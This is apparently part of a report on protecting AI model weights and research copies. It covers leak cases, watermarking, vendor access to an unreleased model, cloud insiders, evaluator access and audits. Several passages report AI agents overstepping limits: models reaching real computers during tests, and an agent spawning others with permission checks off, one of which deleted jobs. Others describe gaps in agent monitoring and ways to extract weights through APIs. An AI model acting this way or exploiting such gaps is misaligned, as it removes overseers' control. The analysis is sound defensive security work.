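In the first arrangement, almost every technical control described so far stops working once the transfer finishes. The contract can require the partner to delete the files, but the lab has to take the partner's word that it did, and Ding's signed statement to Google showed that such assurances can be unreliable. The lab should therefore send files only if neither of the other arrangements would work. If it does send them, it should give the partner's copy its own registry entry, owner and expiry date.

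### Meta's LLaMA, 2023

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Meta gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved, under a licence that barred commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a link on the forum 4chan to a torrent (a download that users pass directly to one another) containing the models. At 2 bytes per parameter, all four took up about 236 GB, small enough to fit on an ordinary home hard drive.

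Meta has never publicly named the person responsible. Approved researchers appear to have received identical files, in which case no one could tell from the weights whose copy had leaked. Meta sent takedown requests to websites that offered the weights or tools for downloading them, but a torrent has no central server to shut down. Within weeks, hobbyists were running compressed versions on laptops. Two US senators wrote to Meta in June asking how it had assessed the risk of misuse. In July the company released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download and use commercially.

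The LLaMA leak shows the weakness of approving recipients one at a time. A leak can be likely overall even if each approval looks safe, as in the earlier headcount calculation. But Meta wanted many researchers to have LLaMA, so the leak doesn't show what would happen to a copy that a lab shared with two carefully chosen partners.

### The Mistral model, 2024

In late January 2024 an anonymous user posted a 70-billion-parameter model called "miqu" on Hugging Face. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of a model that the French company Mistral sold only through an API. A few days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. Mensch said it was an old model that Mistral had built by further training Meta's Llama 2 so that the company could start working quickly with a few customers.

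The leaked copy was quantised, and Mensch said it also carried a watermark, a hidden mark that identifies a file's origin. He didn't explain how it worked or whether it had led Mistral to the customer. Mistral didn't publicly name the customer or the employee. Mensch left a comment suggesting that the poster credit Mistral, but he didn't demand that Hugging Face remove the files. Other users expanded the quantised weights back to 16 bits, then fine-tuned the result and merged it with other models.

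Mistral could be relaxed about the leak because it had already trained better models. The leak would have been far more serious if the customer had received Mistral's newest model. The case is good evidence for sending a partner the weakest copy that meets its needs. It also shows that outsiders can build on a compressed copy. At five bits per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up only about 44 GB.

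### Marking each partner's copy

A lab that gives every partner a slightly different copy has a better chance of tracing a leak. In one simple design, the lab secretly picks 10,000 weights and moves each one slightly up or down, in a different random pattern for each partner. The changes are too small to affect the model's answers. If a copy leaks, the lab compares those 10,000 weights with its original to see which partner's pattern they match.

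Two random patterns of 10,000 marks agree in about 5,000 places by chance, and the number rarely differs from that by more than 150. Suppose the thief compresses the model, which scrambles 90% of the marks. The surviving 1,000 all match the right partner's pattern, and about half of the other 9,000 match by chance, which gives about 5,500 matches. That is far too many to be a coincidence, so the lab can still identify the partner.

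These figures are an illustration, and a real scheme would also have to survive fine-tuning and merging. Two partners who compared their copies could find about half of the marked weights, because their patterns differ there. A watermark may discourage a leak if the partner's staff know about it, but it can't stop one. After a leak, the lab can use the watermark to work out which partner to investigate, but the lab can identify the employee only if the partner keeps good read logs.

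### The contractors who reached Mythos Preview

In April 2026 a few contractors used Anthropic's models without permission, although they never held any files. They worked for data-labelling vendors, whose staff write and rate examples for training. According to The Next Web's summary of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, the contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and then used models outside their assigned work. According to ai.rud.is, the flaw was in a data-collection platform, and the contractors reached the models through the vendor environment rather than Anthropic's production API.

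The route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time, without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip, contained the access within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. The contractors did not take any model weights or reach customer data or the company's core networks.

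The ninety-minute response was fast, but the contractors had already had access for two weeks. Anthropic's own monitoring apparently didn't raise the alarm first. If each contractor's key had worked only for the model they were supposed to rate, a stolen key wouldn't have given access to Mythos Preview. An alert for any key that called an unusual model could have shortened the two weeks considerably.

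Another account probably describes the same incident, though neither Anthropic nor the press reports confirm this. On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that members of a private group on the chat service Discord had been using Mythos regularly and had given a live demonstration. The Next Web reported in April that a current employee of one of Anthropic's contractors appeared to have been involved. Anthropic said at the time that it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". One person quoted by Fortune (2026) thought a leak was bound to happen as Anthropic let more people use the model, which is another instance of the headcount problem.

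Vendors had vetted these workers themselves. Anthropic's risk report says that many vendors' screening couldn't have stopped even the less capable of the attackers Anthropic worries about, and that before April such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of these vendors. Anthropic's February report did not consider the platforms as a source of risk. A lab gains little from carefully vetting the 30 researchers who have access to a checkpoint if a vendor's new recruit can query the same model with its filters off.

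Someone who can only send queries can still copy part of a model's ability through distillation. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi considers this the main worry about the April incident, but notes that Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk from biological misuse to be low. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and the resulting model improves at high-risk tasks. Ten contractors could have collected that many in two weeks at about 71 each per day, which might look like ordinary work.

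A daily limit for the whole vendor would catch this better than a limit for each person. If the vendor needed only 100 conversations a day with a particular model, a limit set at that level would mean that collecting 10,000 took at least 100 days. Anthropic also shortens and rewrites some of its models' visible reasoning to make transcripts less useful for training. As of July, it had applied the newest version of this defence only to Fable 5, and it said its defences were not yet very robust against deliberate attempts to get round them.

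Keeping records of queries also helps, since an attack may be visible only across many requests. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic is moving towards keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models, partly because it has caught several attacks only by looking at requests together. Customers who pay for an arrangement in which the company stores nothing would lose it on those models. A lab can make logging a condition of access for evaluators and vendors who use unreleased models.

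### Whether cloud staff count as insiders

Cloud companies present a harder problem than vendors, because the weights themselves are on their machines. In November 2025 a critic argued online that this put Anthropic in breach of its own ASL-3 commitment. The argument had four steps:

1. Anthropic had committed to being highly protected against corporate espionage teams.
2. Its weights run in many ordinary data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it.
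3. If a senior executive at one of them approved a theft, that company's own spies could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
4. A competent team with that much access could extract the weights, because data centres don't yet have the protections that would prevent it.

The critic thought such a theft unlikely, estimating about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worthwhile within a year. But the critic argued that a written commitment should be kept as worded. Defenders of Anthropic replied that the companies had far more to lose than to gain, since a theft would be a serious crime and could ruin their cloud business.

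Anthropic's deputy head of information security replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deployed models, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions, but gave no details of particular partners. A second employee first said that the scenario was out of scope because the policy had excluded sophisticated insiders since May 2025. The critic objected that almost everyone reads "insider" as someone who works for Anthropic, and estimated that counting cloud staff as insiders would raise the number of excluded people from 50 or 100 to two or three thousand.

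The second employee then gave a narrower reading, in which a sophisticated insider was someone with *authorised* access to the weights, which few people at partner companies had. The standard therefore covered cloud staff who could reach the machines without that authorisation, and the employee had the impression that Anthropic was well protected against them. But the employee wasn't fully informed about the partners' controls and didn't know why the policy used different words.

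Those words refer to people with access to "systems that process model weights" (see the earlier discussion of insiders). The table shows what follows from each reading.

| Who counts as a sophisticated insider | Are cloud staff without authorised access to the weights in scope? | What would put Anthropic in breach |
|---|---|---|
| Only Anthropic's own employees | Yes, as outside attackers | Cloud staff could extract the weights without much difficulty |
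| Anyone with authorised access to the weights, at any company | Yes | The same |
| Anyone with access to machines that process the weights, at any company | No | Nothing that cloud staff with such access do |

Either of the first two readings is more reasonable than the last, which follows the definition's wording most literally but fits the rest of the policy badly. The policy listed "internal employees" as a separate group of attackers, and it required Anthropic to document how models in a partner's environment would meet the standard. That requirement would mean little if everyone who ran the partner's machines were exempt.

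On both of those readings, the question is a technical one that outsiders can't settle. Another participant in the dispute pointed to Amazon's Nitro System, a design that gives Amazon's staff no way to log in and read a customer's data. The security firm NCC Group reviewed it and found no gaps in that claim. The review is good evidence that a curious administrator couldn't read the data, but weaker evidence that a team able to open the server and attach equipment couldn't, since physical attacks on such hardware have a long record of success. The critic therefore showed only that a breach was possible.

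The definition of "insider" determines whether Anthropic broke its promise, but doesn't affect how hard the weights are to steal. The definition still matters to an assessor, because a lab could pass an audit by calling a large group of people insiders and then excluding them from the attackers its controls should stop. A policy can avoid this by listing cloud technicians, cloud executives and the lab's own researchers separately, and stating whether the controls should stop each group.

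Anthropic has since replaced the policy that the dispute was about, but the underlying problem remains. Its August 2026 risk report again lists corporate espionage as in scope and sophisticated insiders as out of scope, according to ai.rud.is. Anthropic also warns in the report that it is adding computing power from providers whose security is unevenly developed. It redacted the caveats to six of its ten main controls on weights, so readers can't tell whether any of the six concerns cloud partners.

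Research copies may be more exposed to this risk than production copies, because labs often use a new cluster for training or experiments before they and the provider have finished fixing its faults. A lab can reduce the risk by sending its most valuable checkpoints only to the providers it has examined most thoroughly, and using newer providers for small or public models.

### Tying the files to approved hardware

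Better hardware would settle more of this argument than a better definition. Confidential computing, described earlier, lets a lab withhold the decryption key until a machine proves what it is running. In September 2026 the company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for doing this with weights on someone else's machines. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes how it works:

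1. The partner receives encrypted weights, along with conditions that the lab has signed.
2. The partner's protected program asks a key broker (the service that controls the keys) for a challenge, a number that it can use only once.
3. The processor, and the GPU if the lab requires it, produces signed evidence that ties the challenge to the exact program now running.
4. The broker checks the signatures and whether the evidence is recent, and makes sure nobody has revoked the certificates behind it.
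5. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the key so that only that program can open it. Otherwise, it sends no key.

The one-time challenge stops a partner from passing the check once and reusing the same evidence later from a different machine. The lab can also withdraw access if the conditions change. This setup would move a customer such as Mistral's from the first row of the arrangements table to the second, because the customer's employees could leak only encrypted files.

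The public demonstration runs the broker and the protected program together in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key, so it doesn't show that the standard works on real hardware. The 91 accompanying tests also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU, so passing them shows only that the software follows its own rules. OPAQUE says that it separately ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers in the cloud. A lab would have to repeat that test on the machines its partner plans to use.

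Even a successful test doesn't rule out the critic's scenario. Someone who physically extracts the signing key from a chip can produce valid evidence for an unprotected machine, and the broker can't tell the difference. Pogorelec notes that such attacks are real and that OPAQUE doesn't claim to have solved them. Withdrawing access also can't recover weights that someone has already decrypted and copied. The standard is a developer preview, so for now it is better suited to trials with less sensitive models than to a lab's strongest checkpoint.

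### Giving outside evaluators deep access

Outside evaluation is one of the main reasons labs give outsiders access to research copies. Evaluators typically test development checkpoints before a release, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI. Evaluators also need more access than the finished product offers, because a model's internal activity can reveal abilities that its answers don't.

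Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort this access into three levels:

- **AL1** is "black-box" access. Evaluators send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning, and receive little other information.
- **AL2** is "grey-box" access. They also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gives each possible next word, and get substantial information about the model.
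- **AL3** is "white-box" access, which includes full internal activity, gradients (the numbers that show how changing each weight would change the result) and fine-tuning.

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for the largest jumps or when the release decision depends on the evaluation. They believe the levels match three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU code of practice, which the code doesn't define in practical terms.

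Researchers use "white-box" to mean different things. Charnock and colleagues explain that an API can offer some white-box tools without giving evaluators the model's parameters. Hurel and colleagues define the term as full access to the weights, architecture, training data and development documents. A lab that promises an evaluator "white-box access" in a contract could therefore have promised the weight files. The contract should list the permitted operations instead.

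The RUSI paper is more useful for working out what could go wrong. It draws on three workshops and consultations, involving 39 experts in total, and assesses six types of access against seven risks: model theft, reconstruction of a model's capabilities, tampering, bypassed safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials and access that persists. It then assigns technical, procedural and contractual measures to the developer, the evaluator or both. The severity ratings are the experts' judgements, not measurements. Google supported the project and people from frontier labs took part, so an evaluator might want to check whether the ratings lean towards caution. Charnock and colleagues instead start from what evaluators need and conclude that labs can probably manage the security risks.

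The table combines the two papers' concerns with the methods described earlier. The last column is a judgement.

| Way to give access | What the evaluator can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to a special version | Test a helpful-only model with its filters off | Someone could misuse the model or distil it |
| An API that shows internal data | Measure probabilities and activity, and fine-tune | The output can reveal the design, and even some weights |
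| A secure enclave | Run approved code on the model and take out results | Slow to set up, and dependent on the hardware |
| An isolated room at the lab | Use almost any method | Travel, and staff time to supervise |

The second method needs more care than it seems to. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators can sometimes work out a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it returns. Raw internal activity can reveal the weights themselves. Much of a language model consists of steps that multiply a list of numbers *x* by a table of weights *W* to produce a new list *y*:

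*y* = *Wx*

An evaluator who can see both the list of numbers entering a table of weights (*x*) and the list coming out (*y*) for enough different words can solve for the table (*W*), just as two equations are enough to find two unknowns. If each list has 16,384 numbers, the table has about 268 million weights, and about 16,384 words are enough to solve for it. At 2 bytes per number, that is roughly 1.1 GB of output. Rounding would make the answer slightly inexact, and a large model has hundreds of such tables, but someone with no output limit could repeat the process for each one. An API for evaluators therefore needs the same reviewed functions and output caps as one for the lab's own researchers.

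Secure enclaves avoid handing over raw data, but Charnock and colleagues caution that they still require all parties to be online at the same time and must become more efficient before labs can rely on them at scale. For most evaluations, an API with reviewed functions is probably the best choice today. The isolated room is a reasonable fallback for the few studies that need complete freedom.

Time often limits evaluators more than the type of access they have. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Setting up an unfamiliar enclave could take most of that time, so the lab should have the environment and accounts ready before the evaluation starts. Others can repeat the tests only if the same version remains available. A lab that deletes checkpoints after 30 days should therefore make an exception for any that outsiders have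 evaluated, and keep them in an offline store once the work is finished.

Charnock and colleagues recommend temporary accounts that expire automatically, so that access doesn't outlast the project. Legal agreements also matter, because an evaluator who works for several labs may unintentionally carry one lab's methods to another.

Query-only access also leaves the lab dependent on how well the evaluator runs its own systems. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computers during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models were deliberately running without their usual safeguards, and they reached the internet because an outside organisation's test environment was misconfigured. This could happen without the evaluator having a copy of the weights. Before a lab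 switches off a model's safeguards for a partner, it should test for itself that the partner's environment blocks the connections it is supposed to block.

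## Testing whether the protection works

A lab has to test its own controls as well as its partners', because a control can stop working without anyone noticing. For example, a fault left Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers off on its human-feedback platforms for eleven months. According to ai.rud.is, the setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the record of what they flagged, so the logs didn't show the problem. Sending one test request that the classifiers should have blocked would probably have exposed the fault the same day.

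Four kinds of evidence can help judge how well a lab protects its research copies. Any of them can be sound for the lab's production systems but not cover its research clusters.

| Evidence | What it can show | Where to check whether it covers research systems |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report or ISO 27001 certificate | The company has ordinary security controls and follows them | The description of the system, or the scope statement |
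| Outside audit of weight security | Particular controls worked in the cases the auditor sampled | The list from which the auditor drew the sample |
| Simulated attack | A team with a certain budget could or couldn't reach a target | The starting point, the target and any systems that were off limits |
| Internal measurements | How often a control works and whether it is improving | The systems and accounts that the measurement leaves out |

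### Certificates and audits

In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls, using criteria from the American accountants' professional body. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls are well designed on a given date. For a Type 2 report, the accountants also test whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An outside body certifies that the company assesses its risks, chooses controls and checks them. The certifier returns every year to review the company again.

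These documents are useful evidence of basic competence. A company that can't show a SOC 2 auditor when it closed former employees' accounts probably can't remove their access to checkpoints either. But the company chooses which systems the accountants or certifiers examine. Labs obtain these documents mainly because customers ask for them, so labs have a strong reason to include the products they sell and little reason to include a cluster where researchers merge checkpoints. Neither standard has rules specific to model weights or specifies a class of attacker the company must withstand.

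An assessor should ask for the full SOC 2 report, which describes the system and the failures the accountants found. For ISO 27001, the assessor should ask for the company's list of the controls it left out and its reasons. If these documents don't mention research clusters, it is safest to assume that nobody examined the clusters.

An audit designed for model weights can go further, but it usually relies on samples. Suppose 5% of a lab's approvals for access to weights were improper. An auditor who checked 25 approvals at random would have a 28% chance of finding nothing wrong. Checking 60 would cut that chance to about 5%.

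An auditor who picks copies from the registry will never pick an unregistered one, however large the sample. It is better to pick files from the storage systems and trace them back to the registry, which also tests whether the registry is complete.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* called for plans to audit samples of the company's controls and for regular tests by expert attackers. Version 3.0 (2026) has rules for outside review of the company's risk reports, including how it selects reviewers and what access they get. Such a review can find weak reasoning, but someone still has to check the storage permissions directly.

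### Simulated attacks

In a penetration test, security specialists look for flaws in an agreed set of systems. A red team has a goal, such as stealing a particular file, and usually tries to avoid detection.

A failed attack shows only that the testers didn't find a route in the time they had. Three testers working for four weeks put in less than three person-months. RAND's OC3 attackers include groups of ten professionals working for several months, which is at least 30 person-months if "several" means three or more. Surviving the smaller test is therefore not enough for a lab to claim SL3, although AI tools let small teams do much more than they once could. In September 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). They did this as part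 of a bug-hunting programme (Rao, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, 2026).

For research copies, the most useful simulated attack starts inside the lab. The tester gets an ordinary researcher's laptop and login, and tries to find a decoy checkpoint, read it, copy it and move it off the network. The lab should record how far the tester gets. If the tester fails only at the last step, the lab is relying entirely on its egress limit, which hardly protects a file as small as an adapter.

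Systems meant to detect attacks need testing too. According to ai.rud.is, a member of METR's staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. The tester found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has fixed some of them.

### Internal measurements

A lab's internal measurements can cover far more than an auditor's sample, but the result depends on what the lab leaves out. According to ai.rud.is's account of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, the company's monitors check every transcript in one category of agent traffic but only 0.2% in another. The cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all happened in the second category. If an agent sent ten harmful requests and the monitor sampled each one independently at that rate, the chance of checking at least one would be only about 2%.

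In another incident in the report, on a cluster with very sensitive resources, an employee whose AI use wasn't logged gave an agent an open-ended task. Because of old instructions, the agent started others with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out only because the jobs disappeared, whereas copying a checkpoint would have left nothing missing.

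Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents, but its monitoring still doesn't cover all employees and all use of sensitive clusters. A lab that reports how many alerts it investigated should also report what share of its research activity could have triggered an alert.

### The December 2026 ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times*, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop criminal groups and insiders. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the newspaper's account. Reuters could not independently verify the report.

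Brianna Rosen, who once worked for the White House National Security Council and has studied how both companies protect themselves, supported the rating on the record, telling the newspaper that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who also led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*), said the labs could do much more and should have to. Neuberger's remarks are an informed opinion about how much the labs spend on security, and don't confirm the rating.

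Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments and said RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. This objection is serious because someone outside the company can study its published policies, interview people and look for weaknesses visible from the internet, but can't count unregistered checkpoints or test who can open them. The lack of access could have made the rating too low, if RAND missed good controls, or too high, if it missed forgotten copies.

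However, part of Rosen's claim about Anthropic doesn't depend on RAND's access, because the company's August report still excludes sophisticated insiders, whom SL3 covers. That argument doesn't apply to OpenAI, so the case for OpenAI's rating depends more on the unnamed sources and Rosen.

It is also unclear from the press accounts whether the reviewers rated research clusters separately from production. Georgakopoulos (2026) reports in *Σοβαρά κενά κυβερνοασφάλειας στα μοντέλα AI των OpenAI και Anthropic* that the concerns extend to sensitive research data as well as the models. A single rating for a whole company could hide weaker protection on its research clusters.

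According to Mehta, Rosen told the *Financial Times* that better protection would require labs to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more strictly and limit employees' access. These steps could slow the development of new models. Rosen also wants the US government to share classified threat assessments and security expertise with the companies.

### What Anthropic's August report concedes

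Anthropic published the report on 14 August 2026, and it covers the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web. Its appendix on weight security excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers who combine previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, meets the standard needed to stop these attackers. According to Faisal, Anthropic said its security for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4 was not good enough and that the company was investing heavily to improve it.

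Anthropic also expects the problem to get harder, for three reasons that ai.rud.is summarises. New computing providers give attackers more places to try. Models are improving faster than defences, which helps attackers become more sophisticated. And as the company blocks other ways to misuse or imitate its models, such as distillation, stealing the weights becomes more attractive.

These statements are good evidence of what the protections are not designed to do, but weaker evidence that the protections work against the attackers they are meant to stop, because Anthropic redacted its caveats to most of the main controls. Keeping weak points secret is reasonable, but outside readers then have to rely on a reviewer who has seen the unredacted version.

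Anthropic told Axios that it trains and evaluates many exploratory model versions it doesn't intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*). The company uses one of them, Model 2, heavily in-house for coding, agent work and generating data. In its February report, Anthropic said it had considered all its models, including those it runs only internally. That includes a model like Model 2, but it isn't clear that it includes an exploratory version that is stored but no longer run.

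OpenAI hasn't published a list of weaknesses in its weight security comparable to Anthropic's, but that doesn't mean it has fewer. thezvi had expected mistakes at least as bad as the ones Anthropic reported, but was surprised that the company disclosed them all. Marking labs down for every fault they disclose would reward the labs that disclose least.

### The Cathedral intrusion

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in under 12 hours (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). The agents got in through flaws in other companies' business software that Anthropic used.

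The agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and messages on Slack, Anthropic's internal chat system, according to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), a Peruvian news report based on *The Washington Post*. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the intrusion also exposed some customers' contact and account details. Anthropic confirmed limited access and said the agents did not reach model weights, source code or conversations with Claude.

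The two companies disagree about how serious the intrusion was and whether Cathedral acted properly. Anthropic said that Cathedral exaggerated the national security implications and broke the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral said it had followed security research standards. Anthropic also said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it blocked the access the same day, and that it had no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws. It is unclear how much of the activity Anthropic would have found without Cathedral's report.

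The agents entered business applications, and none of these accounts describes a route from there to the systems that store weights. Under the controls Anthropic describes, someone who can read Slack messages would still have to get onto an approved network, obtain a second person's approval and move a very large file past the egress limit. Cathedral's published findings don't include an attempt to defeat those controls, so the intrusion doesn't show that the weights were reachable or that the controls would have held.

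Like the recordings at OpenAI, the Slack messages could still help a thief plan an attack on research copies. After an intrusion like this one, a lab should search the exposed messages for keys and storage paths, cancel the keys, and check the read logs of any checkpoint the messages mention.

### A test plan for research copies

The plan below has five measures that a lab can repeat every quarter. The pass marks are proposals, and a lab with less dangerous models could reasonably choose looser ones. The last column contains results for Tern, an invented lab.

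| Measure | How to test it | Pass mark | Tern's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of discovered copies that are registered | Run two different scans on an unannounced day and compare the files with the registry | At least 95% overall, and every highly sensitive copy | 912 of 950 (96%), but only 173 of 180 highly sensitive copies |
| People with standing access to highly sensitive weights | List everyone who could read a file now without a new approval, including through a program they can edit | None | 14 |
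| Open exceptions and their age | List every exemption from a storage, network or logging rule | None past its expiry date or more than 90 days old | 11 open, the oldest for 210 days |
| Time to remove a leaver's access | For each person who left that quarter, find when their last login, session or key stopped working | One hour in the slowest case | 20 minutes in most cases, nine days in the slowest |
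| Planted decoy reads that someone notices | Have a colleague read ten decoys in different places from ordinary accounts | A person investigates at least nine within an hour | Nine |

Tern passes the decoy test, meets the overall mark for registration and fails everything else. A manager who saw only the two good percentages might think the lab was nearly there. The details are more worrying, because several of the failures involve the same evaluation cluster:

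- The seven unregistered highly sensitive copies are 4-bit versions of Tern's strongest model, which an engineer made there for a speed test.
- Nine of the 14 people with standing access can edit an evaluation tool that reads every checkpoint on the cluster. The other five are storage administrators.
- The oldest exception lets the cluster write to an outside cloud account, for a project that ended months ago.
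- The decoy read that nobody noticed came from a cache on the cluster, which the central read log doesn't cover.

Any of those nine researchers could therefore use the tool to copy the compressed model to the outside account without asking anyone. Only the egress limit would slow them down. Tern should close the exception first, because that takes minutes and blocks this route. It can then move the seven copies into the central store, restrict the tool's account to the models each job needs and empty the cache after every job. The nine-day delay has a separate cause, which is that a script contained the access key of someone who had left. Tern can prevent a repeat by issuing temporary keys.

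Tern's scans found 900 and 800 copies, with 750 in common, so the capture–recapture formula estimates a total of 960, including ten that neither scan found. If none of those ten is registered, the registered share falls to 95%, which barely passes. The true total could be higher if both scans miss the same caches.

Ten decoy reads are too few to measure a detection rate precisely. Detecting nine out of ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. If Tern ran ten tests a month for a year and still detected 90% of them, the range would narrow to roughly 83% to 95%.

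A lab can also pass these tests without becoming safer. It can raise the registered share by scanning fewer places, or appear to remove standing access by automatically renewing every temporary grant. The results should include the number of storage systems scanned and the number of people with temporary access. Someone outside the team that runs the registry should choose the test date, so that nobody can tidy up beforehand.

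### What the accord's auditors will check

The White House said on 3 December 2026 that the six companies in its accord had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters. The auditors will presumably check the internal controls that the accord requires, such as monitoring a model's capabilities and alignment, but the published descriptions don't list their tasks in detail.

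Those descriptions also don't mention stored weights, registries or access to checkpoints. The minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to audit against. It is unclear how much the auditors will publish or whether they will see research clusters.

A lab can settle some of this in its contract with the auditor. The contract could name the research clusters, let the auditor choose the date of the scans and require results for each of the five measures above. The auditor's files would then need strong protection, because they would show where the lab keeps its most valuable copies and which controls had failed.
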